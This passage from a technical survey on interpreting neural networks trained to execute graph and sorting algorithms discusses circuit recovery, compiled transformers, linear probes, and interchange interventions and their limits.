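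A perfect Bellman-Ford network's only loss is the penalty $\eta N$, which is less than $1/(2M)$. An error of half a unit at a single node adds $1/(2M)$ to the loss, so a network that gets a label that wrong has a higher loss than the perfect network, however few parameters it has. And since $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$, a network within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum can't have more than $N$ parameters. The rest of the proof shows that fitting the chosen graphs takes at least $N$ parameters, and that a network with exactly $N$ reduces to a minimum over sums of distances and edge lengths. The training graphs then force the multipliers in those sums to be close to their correct values.

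This is a strong result, but it depends on reaching a nearly minimal loss, and the theorem does not show that training will do so. Gradient descent also can't directly minimize the number of non-zero parameters. Nerem and colleagues therefore used L1 regularization in their experiments, which penalizes the sum of the parameters' absolute values and tends to push unneeded ones to zero. The test error was 0.006 with L1 regularization and 0.288 without it.

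The effect of regularization was clearest when the trained two-step network was run three times in a row, to carry out six steps. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the regularized network's error rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0041, while the unregularized network's error rose from 0.0183 to 0.0951. A network can evidently come close to the right distances over two steps without having learned a Bellman-Ford step precisely enough to repeat it.

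### A guarantee about training

Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) address the missing guarantee about training in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*. They prove that trained networks can execute breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford without error, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. More generally, the result covers any algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages with their neighbours, within fixed memory limits. The inclusion of depth-first search is notable because some trace-trained networks did so badly on it.

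Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues train many small networks on examples that each encode a single instruction of the algorithm in bits. An instruction might specify what a node should write when a certain block of its memory holds a certain pattern. They average the networks' predictions and round the average to zeros and ones. The averaged network then serves as the update rule at every node of a graph. Rounding keeps small errors from building up over many updates.

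The proof relies on strong assumptions: infinitely wide networks, a limit on the number of neighbours a node can have, and numbers of finite precision. Even for message flooding, a simple task in which nodes pass a message on until everyone has it, the calculated bounds reach thousands of networks when messages have fewer than ten bits. Message flooding was the only algorithm that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could feasibly test in their training experiments.

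For interpretability, the bigger limitation is that the designers supply the algorithm line by line, so finding it in the network's behaviour reveals nothing new. The weights would also be hard to read. In the infinite-width theory behind the proof, training barely moves any single weight from its random starting value, and nothing pushes the network towards a sparse circuit. The theorem establishes exact execution without making the weights readable.

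### Seven algorithms in one network

He and colleagues also tried MINAR on a less convenient network, a single processor with 99,712 connections that they trained on seven graph tasks from CLRS-30. Two of the tasks are to find articulation points, which are nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph, and bridges, which are edges with the same property. Two others are Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, and Prim's, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that joins all the nodes.

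| Task | Accuracy on 16 nodes | Accuracy on 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Dijkstra | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |

He and colleagues scored each circuit by how well it reproduced the full network's answers and how much removing it changed those answers. Good circuits now needed hundreds or thousands of path additions instead of ten or fewer, although with 500 additions each circuit was still less than 1% of the processor. Ranking by weight size did worse on most tasks, and it can't distinguish between tasks because it gives the same circuit for all of them. The derivative with respect to each weight often did best, although it was the only method that had missed the ten-connection circuit.

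The circuits for related algorithms overlapped. Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, which all use edge lengths, shared many of their connections. So did depth-first search and the algorithms for finding articulation points and bridges, whose textbook versions are built on depth-first search.

This helps show where the computation happens, but it is a much weaker kind of recovery because He and colleagues did not translate these circuits into steps, as they had with the Bellman-Ford network. For depth-first search, it is unclear what a translation would show, since a network that is wrong about most nodes of a large graph is not running the textbook algorithm there. A circuit can be faithful to such a network without implementing depth-first search.

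### Networks with algorithms written into them

One way to be sure which algorithm a network runs is to skip training and write the algorithm into the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer keeps a vector for every position in a text. Attention layers move information between positions, and the MLP layers between them compute at each position separately.

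Tracr starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match these two kinds of layer. It works out which values each variable can take, turns every operation into an attention or MLP block, arranges the blocks in order, and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the vector. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention layer averages the marks. Twelve of the vector's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold the program's two variables.

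We know which algorithm a compiled transformer runs, but its weights look nothing like trained ones. Most of its weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench*. *Tracr* also shows how easily training can make the known answer inaccurate. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting program into smaller vectors, while penalizing any departure from the original layer outputs. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded each token's target position differently. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for an interpretability method.

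In *InterpBench*, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to match compiled programs under interchange interventions, aiming to get both realistic weights and a known circuit. They also penalized any effect from patching components that were supposed to lie outside the circuit. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers. However, the circuit is a little less certain, because setting the outside components to zero still changed the output.

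Plain attribution patching did poorly on these networks, although it had found all ten connections in He and colleagues' network. The version with integrated gradients did about as well as the best method tested, which intervenes on connections directly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the derivatives in their networks were too small for the plain version to work. A method that succeeds on one network with a known algorithm may therefore fail on another, which is a reason to doubt that it will work on an agent whose algorithm nobody knows.

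Other projects put known algorithms into networks closer to the systems people care about. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes language models that write the weights of game-playing networks directly. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in one of those networks are non-zero, so it too looks more like a program than a trained agent.

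### Recovery without a predicted circuit

Decompiling, the reverse of compiling, starts with a trained transformer and extracts a program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite each small transformer as a very large program in a dialect of RASP. They then remove every part they can while the program still gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Nobody had compiled these networks or worked out their minimal circuits beforehand.

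The method often produced short, readable programs when the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It did not succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs, which is evidence that it does not find a tidy program in every network. It is less clear why the method fails on these networks. Huang and colleagues suggest that they use more tangled mechanisms. But the method also assumes that it can replace a rescaling step with a linear one, and this assumption tends to hold in the networks that do generalize. Some of the failures may therefore come from the method itself.

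### What recovery relied on

Several of the conditions behind the Bellman-Ford result do not depend on supervised labels. For example, engineers could add an L1 penalty to the loss of an agent trained by reward. Sparsity also seems to help outside graph networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes earlier work in which transformers trained with most weights forced to zero contained compact, readable circuits. However, when an agent is trained by reward, the smallest network that scores well does not necessarily run an algorithm that a researcher would recognize.

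Prior knowledge of the algorithm is harder to replace. He and colleagues note that they could easily choose a corrupted input because they had trained the network to run a specific algorithm, and that this choice may be harder when the algorithm is one part of a larger task. In Sokoban, for instance, a researcher would have to decide which features of the puzzle to corrupt before knowing what the agent computes from them.

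The conditions for recovering the ten-connection circuit were:

| Condition | Where it comes from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A correct distance for every reachable node | Training signal | Penalized an error at any single node |
| Training graphs that no smaller network can fit | Training signal | Made Bellman-Ford the cheapest solution |
| A single task | Training signal | Kept other algorithms' connections out of the circuit |
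| Minimum pooling, with an edge from each node to itself | Architecture and input format | Left only addition for the network to learn |
| One round of messages per step of the algorithm | Architecture | Gave each step its own place in the network |
| An L1 penalty, kept on after the network generalized | Regularization | Reduced the circuit from 73 connections to 10 |
| A predicted minimal circuit | Researchers' prior knowledge | Confirmed that the search had found the whole algorithm |
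| An obvious way to corrupt the input | Researchers' prior knowledge | Aimed the scores at the right behaviour |

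## How algorithm variables are stored inside networks

Researchers who don't know an agent's algorithm can still look for its variables, such as the distance to $b$ or the set of nodes a search has just reached (its frontier). But they have to guess how the network stores these variables, and if they guess wrong, they can mistakenly conclude that the variables are absent. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), for example, studied a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being shown the board. Linear probes for whether each tile was black, white or empty did only marginally better on this network than on one with random weights.

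*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) fits linear probes to labels for whether a tile is empty, the current player's or the opponent's, instead of labels for its colour. If the network stores ownership this way, a linear probe for colour will fail even though the information is present. The players alternate, so a direction in the activations that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next.

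### One number per variable

The simplest format gives each variable its own number. Saldyt and Kambhampati used it when they wrote Bellman-Ford directly into the weights of a graph network. Each node's vector has four entries, for distance, visited status, predecessor and the node's own identity. On the three-node graph, with $s$, $a$ and $b$ numbered 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the vector at $a$ changes like this:

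$$h_a^{(1)} = \big[\,4,\ 1,\ 0,\ \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big] \quad\longrightarrow\quad h_a^{(2)} = \big[\,3,\ 1,\ \tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big]$$

The distance falls from 4 to 3 and the predecessor changes from $s$ to $b$. The compiled version of breadth-first search uses the same vector without the distance.

This format is easy to read but leaves little room for error. The decoder identifies the predecessor by picking the node whose number is closest to the third entry. An error of more than 1/6 can select the wrong node when there are three nodes, and an error of more than 1/128 can do so when there are 64 evenly spaced nodes. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this difficulty the scalar bottleneck. They hypothesize that a network must turn its dense internal state into individual numbers to follow an algorithm faithfully, and that training rarely finds such sparse solutions among the dense ones,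 which are far more common but work less well.

They also trained very small networks, with only four numbers per node, from 1,024 random starting points. The best Bellman-Ford network scored 59.1%, or 88.8% with changes to the architecture that suit the algorithm. The best breadth-first network reached 99.6%. A compiled network of about 500 parameters can express either algorithm, so training failed to find an existing solution for Bellman-Ford. This fits the hypothesis, but small networks are often hard to train for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from the effect of the format.

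There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect trained vectors to look different. Suppose one layer writes $h$ and the next reads it through a weight matrix $W$. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh,$$

so a network that stores $Qh$ and reads it with $WQ^{\top}$ gives exactly the same answers. Hardly any of these rotated versions keep each variable in its own entry, and the training loss does not prefer the ones that do. Operations that act on each entry separately break this symmetry, and so does an L1 penalty, because rotation usually turns a few large weights into many small ones. That probably explains why He and colleagues could follow distances through single neurons, although which neurons did the job changed with the random initialization.

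A linear probe can learn any direction in a network's activation space, so it can detect a variable even when its encoding is spread across many neurons. For most trained networks, a probe is therefore a more sensible first tool than a search for a single "distance neuron".

### Decoders trained together with the network

In an imitator trained on hints, a probe has an advantage that it would not have in an agent. Suppose the decoder for the reachability hint predicts a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ here is a constant. If the true hint is $y$ and the loss is cross-entropy, then the gradient with respect to the node's vector is

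$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w$$

If a node has been reached, so that $y = 1$, but the decoder gives it a probability of only 0.2, the gradient is $-0.8\,w$. Gradient descent then adjusts the processor so that $h$ moves in the direction of $w$. Over many examples, training pushes the vectors of reached and unreached nodes to opposite sides of a plane, which allows a linear probe to separate them. A probe fitted afterwards adjusts only its own weights, not $h$.

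The networks also feed their predicted hints back in. Mahdavi and colleagues write the update as

$$H^{(t+1)} = \text{GNN}\big(\big[H^{(t)},\ Z_{\text{inp}},\ Z_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}\big],\ A\big),$$

where $H^{(t)}$ holds the node vectors, $Z_{\text{inp}}$ the encoded inputs, $Z_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$ the encoded hints and $A$ the graph's edges. A probe on the processor's input may therefore recover the distance only because the encoder put it there a moment earlier.

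So when a probe finds the distance in such a network, it succeeds partly because the network was trained to let a decoder read the distance. An agent trained by reward on Sokoban has a decoder for its actions, and often another for the return it expects, but none for the distance from a box to its target. The probe's results on imitators are therefore little evidence of how well it will work on the agent.

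*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023) describes a closely related idea, that gradients from hints constrain the network's representations, as the prevailing hypothesis about hints. It reports that in practice hints helped networks follow the algorithm's trajectory more than they improved the accuracy of the final output. We would expect this if the hint decoders affect what can be read from the vectors more than how the network reaches its answer.

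### Evidence for and against the decoder argument

The clearest support comes from Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. They built a network for insertion sort in which each list element has one of six discrete roles, such as "left element in the current comparison". A virtual node collects information from the whole list, because the other nodes' updates depend on whether the current element has reached its place. Training supervised every role and value at every step. With only this supervision, the network sorted 0% of lists, even at the training length of 16. They then added a linear head to the virtual node and trained it to predict whether the inner loop continues or ends. The network trained with this head sorted 100% of lists at lengths 16, 64 and 128.

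The trained network runs without the head, which is in effect a linear probe used during training. Adding it turned a network that failed completely into one that worked. The information was already available to the virtual node through the list's edges, but supervising the other variables was not enough to make the network represent it.

The same paper also has evidence on the other side. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort, with the usual hint decoders, and the hint loss barely fell over 1,000 training steps. The accuracy of a representative hint stayed low throughout the run. Adding a decoder evidently doesn't guarantee a readable variable. (A thousand steps is a short training run, so the hints might have become more readable later.)

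The final answer was much easier to read. Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the output decoder to the vectors after each step, although the network normally uses it only at the end. Of 64 lists, 13 decoded to a correctly sorted list at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Real insertion sort finished none before step 14. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the network's early arrival at the answer "rush-to-output" behaviour. This result also fits the decoder argument, since the output decoder was the one that training had fitted well.

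Networks trained without hints should provide a cleaner test, but there is little evidence from them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that their hint-free sorting network settled most of its answers early. They too read the intermediate states with the network's own output decoder, which shows when the final pointers become readable but can't show whether the network also keeps something like insertion sort's position markers, for which it has no decoder.

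A better experiment could use their improved hint-free design, which still decodes a set of values and feeds them back in, but puts no loss on those values, so the network can use them for anything. Fitting the same new probes to this network and to its hint-trained counterpart would show how much the hint loss increases the readability of the variables. This comparison seems to be missing from the literature.

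Variables can also become readable without hint decoders. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers, and attributed this to the last layer, which has to separate them. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes more generally that linear decodability results from architectural constraints. If this is right, linear probes may find many variables in outcome-trained agents too. The decoder argument would then hold only in a narrower form, that hint decoders influence which variables are readable, even if they aren't the only cause of readability.

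### The latent space of a Bellman-Ford imitator

Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, studied the overall shape of the activations, whereas a probe tests for one variable at a time. They trained a simplified graph network on Bellman-Ford with hints and 128 numbers per node. They took the maximum of each number over all nodes, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variance across graphs and steps, compared with the 2.3% they would have accounted for if the variance had been spread evenly.

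The network thus uses a small part of its space, but most of this variance is movement between steps, so the leading directions mainly track progress through the run. Taking the maximum over nodes also discards the information about which node holds what. The picture describes the state of the whole graph and can't show where the network stores the distance to $b$.

A more informative experiment used graphs that differ in their edge lengths but lead Bellman-Ford through the same decisions. Pick any number $k(u)$ for each node $u$ and change the lengths to

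$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + k(u) - k(v)$$

If the edges in the three-node graph are one-way, and $k(a) = 1$ while $k$ is 0 for the other nodes, the edges into $a$ shrink from 4 and 2 to 3 and 1. The final distance to $a$ falls from 3 to 2, but its predecessor is still $s$ after the first step and $b$ after the second. Graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters in the latent space, so the network's state reflects the algorithm's decisions as well as the raw lengths. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used a similar idea as a training signal, rewarding similar representations for inputs on which the algorithm executes the same way.

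Each cluster also had one main direction of variation. To test whether the network uses these directions, Mirjanić and colleagues changed the activations while it ran. As a control, they repeated each change with the average of all the clusters' directions.

| Change to the activations | Nearest cluster's direction | Average direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Add noise along the direction | 88.6% | 90.6% |
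| Remove the direction | 63.5% | 5.2% |
| Keep only the direction | 71.7% | 26.1% |

Noise along a random direction left accuracy at 93.2%, so the directions matter. But removing the control direction did far more damage than removing the one chosen to fit the graph, so it is unclear what the chosen direction stores. It may store distance, since graphs in a cluster share their decisions but differ in their distances. Testing this would require an interchange intervention on the distance.

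The network's distances also had a limited range. Errors became more common as the predicted distance rose from 0.75 to 1.5, and above 1.5 every prediction was wrong. Testing on sparser graphs, which have longer paths, cut accuracy from 93% to 87%, and scaling down the edge lengths restored it. A probe that reads distances accurately on familiar graphs may therefore depend on an encoding that fails on unfamiliar ones.

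### Transformers trained on trees and mazes

Transformers trained to write out a path are a useful contrast because their training data includes the correct path but no hints about how to find it. A graph network's design assigns each vector to a node, while a transformer must learn during training which tokens hold which facts.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer trained to find paths in trees. The input lists a tree's edges in random order, and the network writes the path from the root to a goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was right on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen ones. The network first gathers both ends of each edge at the position of the edge's target node, so for an edge from $x$ to $g$, the position of $g$ also holds $x$. It then works backwards from the goal,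 moving up the tree through successive layers. This method, called backward chaining, suits trees because every node except the root has exactly one parent.

When the path is longer than the layers allow, the network chains backwards from several nodes in parallel and can fall back on informed guesses. Brinkmann and colleagues support their account with correlational and causal evidence. A researcher looking for a frontier that spreads outwards from the root would have missed this backward chaining.

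The same procedure can instead store its intermediate results in the text that the network writes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a single-layer transformer that also climbs from the goal to the root, but writes down one node at a time, so the current node can be read without a probe.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes given as lists of connected squares. Linear probes could reconstruct the entire maze from the activations at a single token. Training didn't require the networks to output a map of the maze, so hint decoders can't explain this result. But the input already lists the connections, and gathering them in one place is much simpler than computing a distance or a frontier. Decoding the connections also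 doesn't show that the network uses them.

A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), examined whether the maze representation has a causal role, using mazes of up to 7 × 7 squares. According to the summary of this research in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the follow-up used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. According to the same summary, it showed that the representation does have a causal role and that the transformers can reason with more features active than they encountered in training.

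### A spectral solution to shortest paths

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes, where every edge counts as one step. The transformers reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, and the researchers found no sign of Bellman-Ford or other dynamic programming. Instead, the network appeared to place the edges on a kind of map and then move towards the target.

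The map is close to one from spectral graph theory. Its starting point is the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. If $A$ is the line graph's table of connections and $D$ is the diagonal matrix that counts each node's neighbours, the normalized Laplacian is

$$\bar{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvectors of $\bar{L}$ with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge coordinates, and edges near each other in the graph tend to have similar coordinates. In a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, the first such eigenvector puts the three edges at 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Suppose the path has reached node 2 and the target is node 4. The edges at node 2 lie at 0.71 and 0, and the target's only edge lies at −0.71. The edge at 0, which joins nodes 2 and 3, is closer to the target's edge, so the next node is 3.

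Each edge in the input ends with a special marker token. Cohen and colleagues found the map in the vectors at these tokens after the first layer. In the version with four attention heads, distances between these vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with distances between the spectral coordinates. In the second layer, one head attended to the edges of the current node and another to the edges of the target.

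A probe for distance from the source would find nothing at these markers, because the network computes their vectors before it receives the source. The edges come before the question in the input, and this kind of transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones. The network can still find shortest paths by comparing positions on the map once it has the question.

This evidence is mostly correlational, because nobody changed an edge in the network's internal map of the graph to see whether the path changed. Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that follows the spectral rule, and it scored 99.32%, almost the same as the network. But any good shortest-path program would score close to 100%, so the match is weak evidence unless the two make the same mistakes. The program also needed more coordinates for about a fifth of the graphs. Cohen and colleagues also predicted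 that the network would need vectors with more than 45 numbers, because a graph of 10 nodes has at most 45 edges. Networks with 64 numbers per vector learned the task, while networks with 32 learned it only when the graphs had fewer edges. This supports the idea that the network stores information about every edge, but other algorithms that do so might need vectors just as large.

| Network | Variable | Location | Causal evidence |
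|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford imitator | State of the execution, probably including distances | A few directions in the node vectors | Removing directions lowers accuracy, but the control does more damage |
| Tree transformer | Both ends of each edge, then the path back from the goal | The position of each edge's target node, then successive layers | Reported alongside correlational evidence |
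| Maze transformers | Which squares connect | A single token's activations | Reported in the follow-up with sparse autoencoders |
| Shortest-path transformer | Position of each edge on a spectral map | The marker after each edge | None on the activations; a prediction about vector size held |

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of language models that reason in vectors instead of words, describes a finding that a single vector can hold several possible next steps at once, which lets the model carry out something like breadth-first search. If a search frontier consists of nodes $a$ and $b$, the vector might be roughly the sum of a vector for each. A probe that outputs only the most likely node would find one and miss the other, while a separate yes-or-no probe for each node could find both.

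The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied in 2024 falls between the imitators and outcome-trained agents, because it was trained to match the results of a search but had no labels for the search's steps. Any look-ahead inside it is therefore weaker evidence about what reward alone would produce than look-ahead in an outcome-trained agent would be.

### Features that recur and features that follow the decoder

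Across these architectures, networks tend to store information about an item at that item's position. Graph networks have to do this. The tree and shortest-path transformers did not have to, so they are better evidence that the pattern will carry over to other networks. The "path channels" of a Sokoban-playing agent also fit the pattern, but the maze transformers do not, because they store a whole maze in one token. Networks also commonly store variables along directions in activation space instead of in single neurons. The main exceptions so far are networks trained with sparsity penalties.

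Which variables a network stores depends largely on what it has to output. Training with distance hints encourages imitators to make distances readable at every step. In the sorting network, the final order was readable far earlier than insertion sort would have determined it. The shortest-path transformer only had to output the next node, and a map was more useful for that than a list of distances. For an agent trained by reward, it makes sense to probe first for future actions and expected return at the positions they concern. If a probe doesn't find the distances a textbook algorithm would compute, that is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't search.

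## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm, and how the claim fails

Researchers test whether a network uses a variable as an algorithm would, rather than merely storing it, by changing the variable's value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. This test is much stricter than probing, but networks have passed it without running the algorithm, including some untrained ones.

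### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, most simply with a constant. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions in the same direction. The algorithm abstracts the network if

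$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher makes the corresponding change to the algorithm and runs that. The two results have to agree.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, locates them by assigning each variable its own group of neurons. The groups cannot overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group.

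The three-node graph shows what a test looks like. Its edges are $s$–$a$ of length 4, $s$–$b$ of length 1 and $b$–$a$ of length 2, so Bellman-Ford gives $b$ a distance of 1 after the first step and $a$ a distance of 3 after the second. In another run, the source run, the edge $s$–$b$ has length 3, so $b$'s distance after the first step is 3. A researcher copies that value into the original run before the second step. Bellman-Ford then predicts

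$$x_a = \min(4,\ 3 + 2) = 4,$$

so the distance of $a$ should change from 3 to 4. The distance of $b$ itself should return to 1, because the original edge from $s$ still offers 1 in the second step.

The source run's own final distance for $a$ is also 4, so a patch that accidentally copied the whole answer would pass the test. Lengthening $s$–$a$ to 10 in the source run prevents this. The source run then ends with 5 and the original with 3, but the predicted result of the patch is still 4, which neither run produces by itself.

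Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. For $N$ pairs of an original input and a source input,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_n = y_n\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's output after the patch and $y_n$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, credit the measure to earlier work by Geiger and others. A score of 100% on every possible pair would establish the abstraction for interventions of this type, but researchers can only test a sample.

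Most networks do not keep a variable in its own neuron, so researchers first have to find it. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns an invertible map $\phi$ from the activations to new coordinates. It then exchanges the first $k$ coordinates and maps the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\Big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{1 \dots k},\ \phi(h_{\text{original}})_{k+1 \dots d}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations, and in the original method $\phi$ is a rotation. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$, but not the network's weights, to make the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers measure the accuracy on new pairs, but they have still fitted $\phi$, which is part of the test, to the claim they are testing.

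### A shortcut for reachability

He and colleagues trained one network with minimum pooling on both shortest paths and reachability. The labels for reachability came from breadth-first search. To make the test harder, they added tree graphs in which more nodes are unreachable. The network scored 100% on reachability.

MINAR found a circuit with 11 of the network's 18,432 connections, only one more than the Bellman-Ford circuit. The weights showed that the network computes its reachability score from a neuron $z$, which holds an internal version of the shortest-path distance:

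$$r = -0.2927\,z + 2.6463$$

A positive score means "reachable". The answer switches where $r = 0$, at

$$z = \frac{2.6463}{0.2927} \approx 9.04.$$

Unreached nodes keep a distance near the starting value of 1,000, so the network normally classifies them correctly. It can misclassify nodes that are reachable but far away. If $z$ equals $c$ times the true distance, the network classifies every node beyond a distance of $9.04/c$ as unreachable. If $c = 1$ and all the edges in the three-node graph are four times as long, the network classifies $b$, at distance 4, correctly and $a$, at distance 12, incorrectly. If $c = 0.1$, the limit is 90.4 and both answers are right. Whatever the value of $c$, the perfect score means that no reachable node in the test graphs was beyond the limit.

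Some interchange interventions would support the claim that this network runs breadth-first search. Suppose a graph is a chain $s$–$b$–$a$ with edges of length 1, and a node counts as reached if its distance is below the limit. We replace $b$'s distance with 1,000, taken from a run in which $b$ is unreached. Under breadth-first search, $a$ should become unreachable. The same should happen under the shortcut, because $a$ no longer gets a finite offer. The two predictions agree because a node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite, which makes breadth-first search a coarser description of Bellman-Ford.

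To expose the shortcut, a researcher has to change $b$'s distance without changing whether $b$ is reached. With $c = 1$, a source run with an $s$–$b$ edge of length 8.5 would work. $b$ still counts as reached, so under breadth-first search, $a$ would stay reachable. But the patch sets $a$'s distance to 9.5, and the network's answer changes to "unreachable".

He and colleagues knew the algorithms and had already seen the Bellman-Ford circuit, which helped them recognize it in the second network. But someone who knew only the task could also have found this shortcut. Reachability doesn't depend on edge lengths, so a researcher could lengthen the edges and check whether the score $r$ changes. It falls steadily as distances grow, long before any answer changes. The network also receives a separate source mark for each task, and in training both marks are always on the same node. Putting them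 on different nodes would show which one the reachability answer follows. The circuit suggests the answer would follow the shortest-path mark, but the circuit alone scores 98.31%, so other connections contribute a little.

### Sorting without following insertion sort

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found evidence that their insertion-sort network takes a shortcut, but they did not identify it. Half of the lists already decoded to a sorted list at step 4, ten steps before real insertion sort finished any of them. They caution that an early solution does not prove which other procedure the network uses.

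An interchange intervention would test the claim more directly, especially if it should make insertion sort return a wrong answer. Suppose the algorithm is inserting the 3 in the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7. It first swaps 3 with 6, which gives 2, 4, 3, 6, 7, and would next swap 3 with 4. If a researcher patches in the signal that the insertion has finished after the first swap, real insertion sort would move on to the 7, find it already in place, and return the list with 3 and 4 in the wrong order. A network that had worked out the full order in another way would probably still return a sorted list.

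Mylonas and Spyropoulos's second network, which uses discrete roles, is much easier to test this way. Only values and roles pass from one step to the next, so there is little room for a hidden second computation. When the network ran on its own predictions, it matched every role in the reference run. This is much better evidence that it implements insertion sort than correct final lists would be, although the designers supplied the roles and the results of the comparisons.

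In this study, only comparison with a reference run of the algorithm showed that step 4 was too early. An investigator without one can still decode the answer after every step and then skip the later steps. If skipping them changes nothing, any proposed algorithm that needs those steps is wrong.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The map $\phi$ can also be the source of an apparent success. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

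| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can |
| Injectivity | Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer |
| Surjectivity | In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output |
| Matching order | The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order |
| Competence | The network solves the task |

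The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, which is the kind researchers normally use. Most of its assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights are almost certainly injective if numbers have unlimited precision. They also note that surjectivity can fail in theory, but that language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

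A network that has memorized the answers for a hundred small graphs shows roughly why the theorem holds. Its activations identify the graph, so a sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can compute $b$'s distance from them and output it as a coordinate. After a researcher exchanges that coordinate, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the resulting mixture to activations that make the network answer 4, because some such activations exist. The intervention then succeeds even though the network never compares two routes, because the comparison takes place inside $\phi$.

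Philosophers had run into a similar problem before. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. According to Geiger and colleagues, many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that the criteria had to be stricter. One stricter criterion is that the mapping must respect interventions, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this is not enough by itself.

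Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In one task, a network must decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors match within both pairs or within neither. With a flexible $\phi$, interchange-intervention accuracy exceeded 80% on a small network with random weights. In trained networks, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find in the early layers. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared.

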